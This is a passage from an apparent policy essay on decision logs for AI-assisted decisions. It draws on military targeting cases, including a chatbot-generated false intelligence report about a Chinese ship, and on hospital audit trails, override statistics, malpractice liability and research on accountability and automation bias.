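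In March, more than 120 congressional Democrats wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask about the use of AI in the campaign and whether the Pentagon would investigate the strike as a war crime. When reporters asked whether AI had played a part, his office referred them to Centcom, which declined to comment because of the investigation. About two dozen Democratic senators later demanded an unclassified account of the strike, and Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported renewed demands on 13 July. At a hearing on 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

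Congress would learn more by asking for the entry for this site than by asking whether AI chose the school, because the Pentagon could truthfully answer no to that question and disclose nothing useful. From the entry, Congress could request the date of the last check, every warning that appeared, who closed each warning, and which Maven functions staff used before the approval. Much of this could be released without revealing how the United States gathers intelligence.

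### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, a chatbot's mistake nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. CNN revealed the episode that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Israel National News (2026), in *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action*, describes the sequence of events. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which went out across the military.

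Four sources told CNN the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the report more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced it. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war".

Each step was a normal office task, but the second use of AI probably did more harm than the first. Many readers would check a claim in a chat window because they could see it came from a chatbot. In the standard format, the same claim looks like the work of an analyst who has weighed the sources.

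A field recording where the claim about the cargo came from would have exposed the mistake. An accurate entry might have read: "Inferred by a chatbot from the manifest and intercepts. No person has checked it against the manifest." The entry would have to appear beside the claim in the report and stay there whenever someone copied or reformatted the text. If it had appeared only in the chatbot's history, it would have helped investigators later, but not the officers planning to board the ship.

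A box marked "AI used" would be much less useful. Staff now use AI for so many things that they would soon tick the box on most reports, including those where AI only corrected the spelling. Readers need to know which claim a model inferred and whether anyone checked it against the original document. A link to the manifest would have let them check the claim themselves.

Commanders can ignore information about a claim's source, as they reportedly did with the warnings about Iran. In this case there is some reason to think they would have heeded it, because officials who learned the claim's source did not go ahead. If the report had included the source from the start, they would have learned it before the aircraft took off.

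CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. To explain the error, investigators would need the prompt, the intercepts that the chatbot retrieved and its full answer. These records may be hard to find, since the National Archives' guidance can let an agency destroy an intermediary record once the final report exists. Officials cited in The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* said that the tools, and the orders and safety standards for using them, differ across the government. One source told CNN that similar errors had occurred since these systems spread through the intelligence agencies.

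### Which strikes used AI

In both cases, journalists learned about AI's role from insiders. For most strikes, nobody outside the military can tell whether AI played any part. A Centcom official told Bloomberg in 2024 that Maven's algorithms had helped narrow down targets for more than 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February that year. The official was unusually specific, but did not say what the software had contributed to each strike.

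Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian deaths from air strikes, compares local news, social media posts and the names of the dead with what the armed forces announce. This can establish who died, where and when, but not whether software found the target in the early Maven strikes, because the site of an explosion holds no evidence of how the target got onto a list.

Even an honest officer may find it hard to say whether a strike "used AI", because Maven can suggest a target, rank it against others, propose a munition or have a language model summarise the documents about it. One officer might say yes because of the summary, while another would say yes only if the software had picked the target. A useful log would record each function separately for every strike, so that the answer did not depend on who was asked.

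Without such records, researchers can make little progress on whether military AI leads to more or fewer civilian deaths. Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which have terrible accidents but may cause fewer deaths overall than human drivers. Critics expect more deaths, because faster targeting allows more strikes. To test either claim, researchers would need to compare civilian deaths in strikes that used a given AI function with those in similar strikes that did not. They would also need the total number of strikes, because more people can die even at a lower error rate if the number of targets grows enough.

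## What records show in hospitals and malpractice claims

Hospital software has recorded for decades which clinician opened which file, and when. Patients' lawyers ask for these records, judges rule on the requests, and researchers have studied how clinicians respond to on-screen warnings. Outsiders can therefore learn far more about decision records in hospitals than in the armed forces.

### What an audit trail captures

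Behind the chart that a doctor reads, an electronic health record keeps an audit trail, which lists each time someone viewed, added, changed, deleted or printed something. An entry normally gives the user, the patient, the time and the action. In an invented case, a man dies at 4 a.m. because nobody acted on a scan that showed bleeding in his abdomen. The trail contains these lines:

| Time | User | Action |
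|---|---|---|
| 21:40 | Imaging system | Filed the scan report |
| 22:05 | Dr A | Wrote a progress note |
| 02:50 | Nurse B | Opened the scan report |
| 09:20 | Dr A | Opened the scan report, then added "Scan discussed with surgeon" to the 22:05 note |

A printed chart may show only the finished note, timed 22:05, which suggests that Dr A discussed the scan six hours before the patient died. The audit trail shows that Dr A first opened the report five hours after the death. Dr A may still be telling the truth, since a colleague could have phoned with the result and doctors on busy wards often finish their notes late, but investigators now know to ask the surgeon.

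In the United States, the Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires hospitals to have mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems holding electronic patient data, but it doesn't specify which fields to record. Federal certification rules for records software required the software to log the user, the patient, the time and the type of action. The main aim was to catch staff who read the files of neighbours or celebrities, so the logs are good for identifying who opened a file but give little evidence of what that person concluded from it.

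In *I v. Finland* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights considered a hospital's failure to record who had read a patient's file. The patient, a nurse with HIV who worked at the hospital, came to suspect that colleagues had read her file. The hospital could not tell her who had, because its system kept only the five most recent consultations, listed them by department rather than by person, and deleted them once the file went back to the archive. Finnish courts rejected her claim because she could not prove that anyone had looked. The European court found that Finland had violated her right to private life, partly because the hospital's poor records had left her with a burden of proof she could not meet. The ruling concerns privacy, but a patient harmed by AI advice that nobody stored would have much the same difficulty proving a claim.

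### Late edits and access times in court

In January 2000, a jury convicted Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, of murdering 15 patients. One of them, Winifred Mellor, died on 11 May 1998. Her computer record contained complaints of chest pain dated earlier, which made a death from heart disease look natural. But the software had also stored when each entry was made, and police found that Shipman had typed in those complaints on the afternoon she died.

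The false dates made this evidence much stronger than a late edit alone would have been. A doctor who adds to a note the next morning may have been busy, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for entering a symptom under a date ten months earlier. Software should therefore store both the time the clinician gives for the event and the time the entry was typed. The trail was also useful because it was recorded automatically and Shipman evidently didn't take it into account.

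In *Vargas v. Lee*, a patient suing over his care at a New York hospital asked for the audit trail for the period after his operation. The trial judge refused, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 2019. It held that the trail was reasonably likely to lead to information about his care, and that the hospital had not shown the request to be improper or too burdensome. The court added that the trail would help his lawyers check whether the records they had received were complete and unaltered.

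Other American judges have refused requests from patients who gave no specific reason for wanting the trail. Their objection is reasonable, because a long hospital stay can produce many thousands of entries, most of them irrelevant. But patients can seldom identify a suspicious edit before seeing the trail. They can largely address the objection by limiting the request to certain days and staff, as the patient in *Vargas* did with the period after surgery.

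### How closely the trail matches the work

Audit trails measure working time fairly well when researchers average over many people. *Tethered to the EHR* (Arndt et al., 2017) used the event logs of 142 family doctors in Wisconsin and validated them by direct observation. The doctors spent 5.9 hours of an 11.4-hour working day in the records software.

The audit trail is less reliable for a single disputed moment. It has no entry for a doctor who reads a result over a colleague's shoulder, and it shows a long viewing for one who opens the result and is then called away. Some vendors' measures of active time stop counting after a few seconds without a click or keystroke, so a doctor who sits still and reads carefully may seem to have spent almost no time on the result. A lawyer should therefore ask for the raw events and not rely on the vendor's summary. Rule, Chiang and Hribar (2020) reviewed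 85 studies that used audit logs to study clinical activity and found that only a minority had checked their measures against another source.

Clinicians' own notes can be less accurate. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, Berdahl and colleagues (2019) had observers follow nine trainee emergency doctors through 180 patient visits. Audio recordings confirmed 38.5% of the body systems that the trainees' notes said they had asked about, and observers confirmed 53.2% of those the notes said they had examined. Observers can miss a brief examination, and nine trainees are a small sample, but the gap is too wide for these limitations to explain all of it. Templates that fill in a normal examination with one click probably explain part of it.

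Copying is another source of false entries. *Digital health technology-specific risks for medical malpractice liability* (Rowland, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2022) lists copy-pasting, fragmented entries and failed alarms among the causes of claims related to electronic records. At one American insurer, such claims rose from seven in 2010 to 22 in 2017/18. The numbers are small, and in a Colorado study of 1,569 claims, only 3% were judged to be plausibly connected to electronic records.

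### Drug warnings that doctors override

When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software may warn that the patient is allergic to it, that it interacts with another drug or that the dose is too high for weak kidneys. Doctors override most of these warnings. A review by van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found override rates between 49% and 96%. *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (Stroud, Curtis and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 42 American physicians about AI in psychiatry. One said of overriding warnings, "I just quickly click through to get them out of my face." The physicians also feared that AI tools would add to their workload and their legal liability.

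Because many of the warnings are wrong or irrelevant, researchers in three studies had reviewers judge whether the overrides were appropriate.

| Study | Setting and sample | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanji and colleagues (2014) | Outpatients, 157,483 alerts | 52.6% | 53% |
| Nanji and colleagues (2018) | Hospital inpatients | 73.3% | About 60% |
| Wong and colleagues (2018) | Intensive care, 2,448 overridden alerts | Not applicable, since all were overrides | 81.6% |

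The averages hide large differences between types of alert. In the outpatient study, reviewers judged 92% of allergy overrides appropriate but only 12% of kidney-function overrides. A doctor who overrides a kidney alert therefore needs to explain why, while an allergy override is only weak evidence against the doctor. Judging both types by the department's overall override rate would be too harsh on some doctors and too lenient on others.

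Inappropriate overrides can harm patients. In the intensive care study, reviewers found 16.5 actual or potential injuries from drugs per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. Some of this difference may come from how sick the patients were, though the difference persisted after statistical adjustment.

The reasons doctors enter do little to tell the two kinds apart. Grizzle and colleagues (2007), in *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug-drug interaction alerts*, examined 291,890 overrides at six American veterans' hospitals. The software required a reason for every override of a critical alert, yet 53% of the responses amounted to no reason, and the researchers judged only 20% useful to a pharmacist checking the order. A hospital would learn more by asking for a reason only at the few alerts where an override is usually a mistake.

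Prosecutors can also use an override log as evidence against the person who made the override. In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, went to get a sedative for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient. She couldn't find it in the computerised drug cabinet, switched the cabinet to override and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. Murphey died. At the trial in 2022, prosecutors stressed the override and the warnings Vaught had missed. The jury found her guilty of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

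Vaught admitted the error from the start. She argued in her defence that nurses at Vanderbilt used overrides every day because problems with a new records system were delaying access to drugs. Kaiser Health News reported that Murphey's care alone had involved at least 20 cabinet overrides in three days. If so, Vaught's override was much weaker evidence of recklessness than it looked, though routine overrides don't explain why she failed to read the label on the vial. As with the old-data warning in the drone case, investigators have to count how often the same event happened without harm before they can judge its significance.

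### A finding that the radiologist rejected

A radiologist can now override an AI program by deciding that an abnormality it marked is nothing, and the mark remains on file. Bernstein and colleagues tested how lay people judge such overrides in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (*NEJM AI*, 2025). In the study, 1,334 American adults imagined themselves as jurors, and each read about a radiologist whom a patient was suing for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer.

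AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the group sizes as 652 and 682, and sets out the five versions of the story, which the researchers assigned at random:

- The radiologist used no AI.
- The AI also missed the abnormality.
- The AI found it.
- The AI missed it, and participants learned that 1% of its "all clear" results are wrong.
- The AI found it, and participants learned that 50% of its alarms are false.

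When the AI had also missed the brain bleed, 50.0% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 72.9% when the AI had found it. For lung cancer, the share rose from 63.5% to 78.7%. These figures come from AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, but those for the brain bleed match the rounded ones in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). With about 130 people per version, the 23-point rise for the brain bleed has a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way, so the effect is clear but could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 points.

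Telling participants the AI's error rates changed the result. Among people who learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share siding with the patient in the brain-bleed case fell from 72.9% to 48.8%, about the same as when the AI had found nothing. Brown University reports that when the AI had also missed the bleed, telling people that only 1% of its all-clear results were wrong lowered the share from half to about a third. Participants may have reasoned that if such a reliable program missed the bleed, it must have been hard to see. In an interview with AJMC (2026), Bernstein suggested that people are prone to "magical thinking about AI" and overestimate its accuracy unless someone corrects them.

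A decision log should therefore store the program's error rates along with its finding, but the share of alarms that are false depends on where the hospital uses the program. Suppose a program detects 90% of bleeds and raises a false alarm on 2% of normal scans. If 20 of 1,000 scans from a general ward show a bleed, the program will raise 18 correct alarms and about 20 false ones, so about half of its alarms are false. If 100 of 1,000 scans from a trauma unit show a bleed, it will raise 90 correct alarms and 18 false ones, so one alarm in six is false. A radiologist who dismissed an alarm in the trauma unit could mislead a jury by quoting the general ward's figure.

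A vendor's performance figures may not hold in a particular hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI in diagnosis, cites a widely deployed program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that performed poorly when outsiders tested it. The program scored 0.63 at telling patients who developed sepsis from those who did not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A hospital can calculate the program's local error rates only if it keeps the program's outputs and later matches them with diagnoses.

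The experiment is a reasonable guide to jurors' first impressions but not to verdicts, because real jurors hear experts from both sides, look at the scan and argue with each other, and the lawyers would dispute the error rate. In the later mock trial, which had 282 participants according to Penn State, an independent first reading helped the radiologist. According to AJMC, nobody yet knows whether it would help when the AI also missed the abnormality. To use this defence, the radiologist needs a log proving that the first reading came before the AI's finding appeared.

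### Blame for rejecting advice and for following it

A doctor can get into legal trouble by rejecting good advice or by accepting bad advice, and a log preserves evidence of both. Rowland and colleagues describe a framework by the law professors Price, Gerke and Cohen that predicts when American courts would hold a doctor liable. They compare it with an experiment in which 2,000 American adults judged similar cases. The outcome depends largely on whether the AI recommended standard care, which is what competent doctors ordinarily do.

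| AI's advice | What the doctor did, with harm to the patient | Lawyers' prediction | Mock jurors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care, correct | Rejected it | Liable | Liable |
| Unusual care, wrong | Followed it | Liable | Possibly not liable |
| Unusual care, correct | Rejected it and gave standard care | Not liable | Mixed |

The last row is the most troubling for doctors. A doctor who provides standard care should be safe from a negligence claim, but some jurors were ready to blame her once they knew that a machine had suggested something better. This would hardly come up if the recommendation had not been stored. The jurors were also more forgiving of doctors who followed bad advice than the lawyers expected, so in American courts the log may pressure doctors more to agree with the software than to question it.

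Whether that pressure would be useful or harmful depends on how often the software is right. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women that Sánchez describes, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. But 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group had a cancer diagnosed between screening rounds. If a country screens two million women a year, that rate means about 3,100 of them will later have such a diagnosis and reason to ask what score the software gave their scan. Most of these cancers may have been invisible or not yet present at screening, but a high score on file would make that hard to argue.

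English law handles the problem somewhat differently, since a judge decides negligence claims without a jury. Under the test from *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did. *Bolitho* (1997) added that the opinion must stand up to logical analysis. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) reports that the taskforce, a group of senior lawyers and judges, thinks *Bolam* still applies when doctors use AI. Hospital trusts also have a non-delegable duty of care, so they remain responsible to the patient even when someone else supplies the tool.

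Doctors' representatives are still worried. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors in legal disputes, gives the example of an AI that wrongly recommends a higher dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, and causes severe bleeding. It warns that clinicians could be "held wholly liable" in such cases (Patient Safety Learning, 2026). This seems overstated for hospital staff, because the state's indemnity schemes, which NHS Resolution runs, cover negligence claims over NHS care even if staff used AI in ways their hospital had not approved. The schemes don't cover defence against criminal charges of gross negligence, and they can't protect a doctor's reputation.

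### Keeping, summarising or discarding the AI's findings

| Policy | Advantage | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the full finding, with scores and marked images | Supports replays, local error rates and claims against the manufacturer | Every rejected finding is available to the patient's lawyer |
| Summarise it in the radiologist's report | Short, and gives the radiologist's reason | The person whose judgement is in question decides what the summary contains |
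| Discard it after the radiologist signs | No rejected findings for a jury to see | Also destroys evidence in the radiologist's favour |

A hospital that discards the AI's findings loses evidence that could help its defence as well as evidence that could hurt it. In the mock-jury study, participants treated the radiologist most harshly when the AI had disagreed, but the AI's agreement, together with its error rate, was the best evidence for the defence. A vendor's server may also hold a copy of a discarded finding, which the patient's lawyer can obtain and use to tell the jury that the hospital deleted its own. A hospital may generally follow an ordinary deletion schedule, but courts can penalise it for destroying evidence once it should expect a claim. The worst policy would be to keep the findings that agree with the radiologist and delete the rest.

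A summary is a useful addition to the full finding. From a note such as "AI marked the left frontal lobe; judged to be an artefact from movement", the next doctor can learn how the mark was interpreted, which a score of 0.71 does not show, and an expert can check that interpretation against the scan. But if the hospital keeps only summaries, it will have no record of a mark that the radiologist overlooked, and these are the cases in which the record matters most.

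NHS Resolution comes close to recommending full storage. It tells hospitals to keep clear audit trails of how staff considered the AI's outputs and to document any reasons for following or overriding them. Hospitals should also know which version of each tool was in use at a given time, log how they monitor it for drift, and control who may change its thresholds. NHS Resolution says its guidance appeared alongside the report of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare on 10 September 2026.

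According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* (2026), the commission recommends continuous monitoring of AI in real use. The college supports the plan, but such monitoring seems impossible if hospitals delete the AI's findings. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* includes a complaint that the commission made no specific recommendations on product liability law, leaving doctors at risk of being blamed for software errors. Storing the findings would at least give those doctors some evidence to show a court.

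### Claims that arrive three years later

NHS Resolution says English courts have not yet clarified what standard of care applies when doctors use AI. It describes AI as still relatively new in claims and asks hospitals to report potential claims early. It expects patients to claim against the hospital far more often than against the developer, and names three questions likely to cause difficulty: whether the clinician relied on the AI appropriately, whether its use followed guidance and training, and whether anyone disregarded its known limitations. Only the first concerns the individual decision, and to answer the other two a hospital needs training records, contracts and reports of earlier faults.

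Errors are harder to account for when claims arrive years later. NHS Resolution's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) reports an average of three years between an incident and a claim. A patient harmed by an AI tool in December 2026 might make a claim in late 2029, after perhaps a dozen software updates. A hospital that kept its logs only for the AI Act's six-month minimum would have deleted them long before then.

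Few claims reach a judge. NHS Resolution received 15,236 new clinical claims and reported incidents in the year to March 2026 and resolved 11,841 claims, 84% of them without court proceedings. Only 16 clinical claims went to trial, and the patient received damages in six. The log will therefore mostly influence settlements, in which lawyers decide privately whether a claim is worth paying. A clear record may help patients by bringing an early offer. But judges will rule on very few AI logs, so hospitals may wait years for guidance on what a good one contains.

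### Logging each AI result in radiology and pathology

Radiology already has most of the technical means for decision logging. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, lets a program store its findings as a separate object next to the scan, with the algorithm's name and version. The AI Results profile, from the standards initiative IHE, specifies how hospital systems should exchange these objects. The American College of Radiology runs a registry, Assess-AI, that compares AI outputs with radiologists' reports to monitor performance.

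These arrangements record the machine's result better than the person's response. A complete entry would also include when the finding appeared, whether the radiologist had already formed an opinion, and what she did with the finding. Comparing the finding with the final report is an easy substitute that works for large numbers of scans. But in a disputed case, it can't show whether the radiologist rejected the finding or never saw it, because the report won't mention the finding in either case.

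Pathologists examine tissue on digital slides so large that nobody views a whole one at full magnification. In *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) review AI agents that choose where to zoom in on a slide and which tool to use next. They found no system with regulatory clearance to diagnose on its own, so pathologists keep final responsibility. They also note that recording an agent's steps may make its actions easier to inspect without accurately showing how it reached its answer.

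For such an agent, logging only the final answer would leave out the most likely source of error. If the agent misses a tumour, an investigator needs to know whether it examined that area and judged it normal, or never looked there. The log should include the coordinates and magnification of each region the agent viewed and the regions the pathologist opened afterwards, along with the tool calls that any agent's log needs. The coordinates take up almost no space. Storing the slide costs more, but the laboratory needs it for the patient's care anyway.

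Hospitals can also check AI output by sampling. Accurx, whose software writes consultation notes, told Healthcare Management that it reviews a random sample of notes every month, while clinicians review and sign every note. Monthly samples are good for finding common faults, but they will rarely include a note that a patient later disputes, so they can't replace a log of each result.

### Hospitals and armed forces compared

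Hospitals give outsiders more access to records than militaries do. A patient can ask a court for the audit trail of her own care, as in *Vargas*, while the family of someone killed in an air strike usually can't find out whether software was involved. Researchers can also study ordinary hospital decisions, not just disasters. Reviewers have judged thousands of overrides in cases where nothing went wrong, so an expert witness can say that overriding a certain alert is usually sensible. No comparable statistics are public for officers who dismiss warnings that intelligence is old.

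Hospitals also have a legal reason to preserve evidence, since a missing record can make them lose a case. Secrecy protects armed forces from much of this pressure. Some of that secrecy is legitimate, because a targeting cell's audit trail could reveal sources and methods in a way that a hospital's could not. But that risk doesn't explain why an armed force could not publish its override rates by type of warning.

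Hospitals are no better than militaries at designing warnings that people read. The doctors who clicked through drug alerts and the commanders who reportedly bypassed warnings before the strike on Minab all faced more warnings than they felt they had time for. Hospitals also do not reliably record what was on the screen. An audit trail may show that a doctor opened the results page at 22:05, but not whether the abnormal value was visible or three screens further down. The prosecution of Vaught suggests that hospitals are just as likely to leave the blame with the last person in the chain. Vanderbilt faced no criminal charges, although the cabinet log that helped convict its nurse could also have shown how routine overrides had become.

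## How being recorded changes people's decisions

In experiments, people who expected to have to justify their decisions to someone sometimes checked a machine's advice more carefully and sometimes chose whatever was easiest to defend. Psychologists call this expectation accountability. A decision log creates it only if operators believe that someone will read the log.

### Evidence that accountability reduces automation bias

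Much of the evidence comes from a flight simulation developed by NASA. In *Automation*, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students steered with a joystick, followed their position on a map and watched gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong recommendations. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map never were.

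Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, although the correct information was on the same screen. They estimated that about 82% of the aid's recommendations were correct, when the true figure was 94%, so excessive faith in the aid doesn't explain these errors. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

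In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used a similar simulation to test whether accountability would reduce such errors. They made some students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions, others for something narrower, such as speed, and the rest for nothing. Students who were accountable for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong recommendations. What people are accountable for therefore seems to matter, and managers who look only at the response times in a log make operators accountable for speed.

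In another simulation, reported in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates performed a combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, reviewed both experiments and reports that accountability reduced errors in each. But Wilkins points out that in earlier research the experimenter was in the room as an authority figure, whereas most operators work without one.

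Wilkins therefore ran an experiment with no authority figure present. Forty people played a game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected to be interviewed about their decisions, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data. This is close to comparing people with and without a log, although the interview may have mattered more than the recording. The group that expected an interview shared more resources, and the individual scores of the person and the machine changed, but their combined score did not change significantly. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, which seems to report the same experiment, adds that this group took more time.

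Results with professionals are less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias* (1998), tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis. It may just mean that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check more. Imposing accountability may also have added little because pilots already feel so accountable.

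Reminding people of their responsibility may achieve less than telling them how the system fails. In an experiment with software that helps select job applicants, people who were told about the system's errors checked its output more thoroughly, while those who were told about their own responsibility did not.

Accountability can help only where more effort would have prevented the error. Operator B in the drone example might have opened the identity page if she had expected to explain herself, but a radiologist who has never learned to recognise a rare tumour will miss it however carefully she looks. Sánchez reports that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failures about as much as biases in thinking do.

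### When accountability improves thinking

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research and concluded that accountability leads to more careful, self-critical thinking only under fairly special conditions. Before forming an opinion, people must learn that they will have to justify it. They must not know the views of the person they will answer to. That person should be well informed, want accuracy, care more about how people decided than about the result, and have a legitimate reason to ask. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock added that people need to respect whoever they answer to and must not feel pressure to defend what they have already said or done. He also said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

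*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) reports an experiment that shows why the conditions matter. In it, 325 people gave their opinions on four political issues, including capital punishment. Some expected their answers to stay anonymous, while others expected to defend them to a liberal, to a conservative, or to someone whose views they did not know. Half of all participants wrote down their thoughts before taking a position, and half did so afterwards.

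People who knew the other person's views moved their own towards them. People who didn't know those views, and wrote down their thoughts before taking a position, considered more sides of the issue and anticipated objections. Those who had already taken a position mostly thought of reasons they were right. The experiment measured how complex people's thoughts about politics were, so it is better evidence about how people respond to accountability than about whether they make fewer mistakes.

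A typical decision log meets few of the conditions reliably.

| Condition | Whether a typical decision log meets it |
|---|---|
| People know beforehand that they may have to explain | Usually, though a review that happens once in several years may feel remote |
| They don't know what the reader wants to hear | Often not, because operators know whether their superiors prefer speed or caution |
| The reader cares about how they decided, not the result | Rarely, because people seldom open an entry until something has gone wrong |
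| The reader is well informed and wants accuracy | Yes for an expert reviewer, less so for a jury |
| The reader has a legitimate reason to ask | Yes for an inquiry, doubtful for a manager comparing staff |
| They are not yet defending a decision | No, if the log asks for the reason afterwards |

The last row is a particular problem for stated reasons. Operator B entered hers 46 seconds after approving the attack, when she had a strong motive to justify it. She might also have misremembered what she saw. In their study of pilots, Mosier and colleagues found that participants describing their decisions tended to "remember" cues they had expected but that were absent. An operator may therefore honestly log a check she didn't make.

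An organisation can do more to change the condition about results than any of the others. Process accountability means making people answer for how they decided, and outcome accountability means making them answer for how things turned out. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) lists experiments in which process accountability led people to search more thoroughly, give more realistic probabilities and abandon failing investments sooner. One proposed explanation is that people think less rigidly when they know a defensible procedure will protect them if they are unlucky.

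However, Patil and colleagues doubt that these benefits carry over to real organisations. Participants usually didn't know which procedures the experimenters considered good, so they had to think about what anyone might criticise. Employees generally know which procedure their organisation approves, and can satisfy a reviewer by following it even when it is bad. If the approved procedure for drones was to read the alert and approve within ten seconds, process accountability would have made Operator B more likely to do that.

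The best form of accountability may also depend on the task. Patil and colleagues cite experiments by de Langhe and others in which outcome accountability made people worse at simple analytical tasks but better at tasks that required judging a whole pattern at once. Checking a drone against a register resembles the first kind, and reading a scan is probably closer to the second. Radiologists may therefore benefit from regularly learning which of their readings were wrong, as long as the purpose is feedback, not punishment.

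### The cost of disagreeing

Many systems ask operators for a written reason when they override a recommendation but not when they accept one. The designers may only want to learn from disagreements, but the requirement discourages overrides by making them more work than accepting.

Suppose an operator makes 200 decisions in an eight-hour shift, and each override takes 30 seconds to explain. If she overrides 10% of the recommendations, she spends ten minutes a shift on explanations. A colleague who accepts every recommendation has none to write, so at an average of 2.4 minutes per decision, he can handle about four more cases. A manager who compares only their output will conclude that he is the better worker.

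The tax matters most when the operator is unsure. Let p be the probability, in her view, that the recommendation is wrong. Let L be what a wrong decision costs her personally, expressed in seconds of her time and assumed to be the same whichever way she errs. Accepting then costs her pL on average, and overriding costs her (1 − p)L + 30. Overriding is less trouble only if

p > 1/2 + 15/L

If the operator loses the equivalent of five minutes when a decision is wrong, she should override once she is more than 55% sure that the system is wrong. If most errors never come back to her and the average loss is one minute, the threshold rises to 75%. At 30 seconds or less, overriding never saves her time, even if she is certain that the system is wrong. Most people care about patients as well as their own time, so real operators will behave better than this. But the extra work of overriding still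 pushes them towards accepting, especially where errors take years to surface.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that people rely too much on AI partly because the usual arrangements give them the wrong incentives, and it tests alternative incentives in an experiment with 180 participants. The experiment did not vary whether participants had to give reasons. Nobody appears to have measured how requiring operators to give a reason for overriding AI advice affects the number of errors they catch.

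A large medical trial that did not involve AI shows that requiring professionals to give a reason can change what they do. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) reports on 47 American practices. In some of them, doctors who ordered an antibiotic for an infection that antibiotics rarely help had to either cancel the order or type a justification, which then appeared in the patient's record. Over 18 months, inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% in these practices and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control group. The researchers attributed about seven percentage points of the drop to the justifications.

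In that trial, having to give a reason discouraged a choice that was usually wrong, which made the requirement a good policy. Requiring a reason only for overrides of AI advice discourages a choice that is sometimes the last protection against an error. If the system is nearly always right and most overrides are mistakes, discouraging them may still save lives. A hospital should at least check whether this is true before it adds the requirement.

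### Defensive decisions and lost time

A defensive decision is one that a person makes because it will be easy to justify, even though she believes another would be better. The log can encourage such decisions even if people don't have to record their reasons. In the mock-jury study, for example, people judged a radiologist more harshly if the AI had found the abnormality she missed. A radiologist who knows this may order a second scan for a mark she is confident is harmless, causing her patient expense and worry.

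Being recorded pushes people to avoid whichever error their organisation punishes more, so it doesn't always make them more cautious. An air-defence operator who expects blame for letting an attack through will approve doubtful targets, while one who expects blame for hitting civilians will reject them. In his Modern War Institute essay, Santoro recommended setting a rule in advance for weighing the two errors. Such a rule would also protect operators, because those who followed it could defend themselves after either kind of error.

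Professionals also adapt to the people they answer to. *Do the Right Thing* studied staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting. When held accountable, they sometimes emphasised what was socially acceptable to the people they answered to rather than the most accurate information. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, warn that managers may make worse decisions when they try to anticipate a third party's preferences. If a hospital has just spent millions on an AI scan reader, its radiologists may suspect that management would prefer the log to show them agreeing with the AI.

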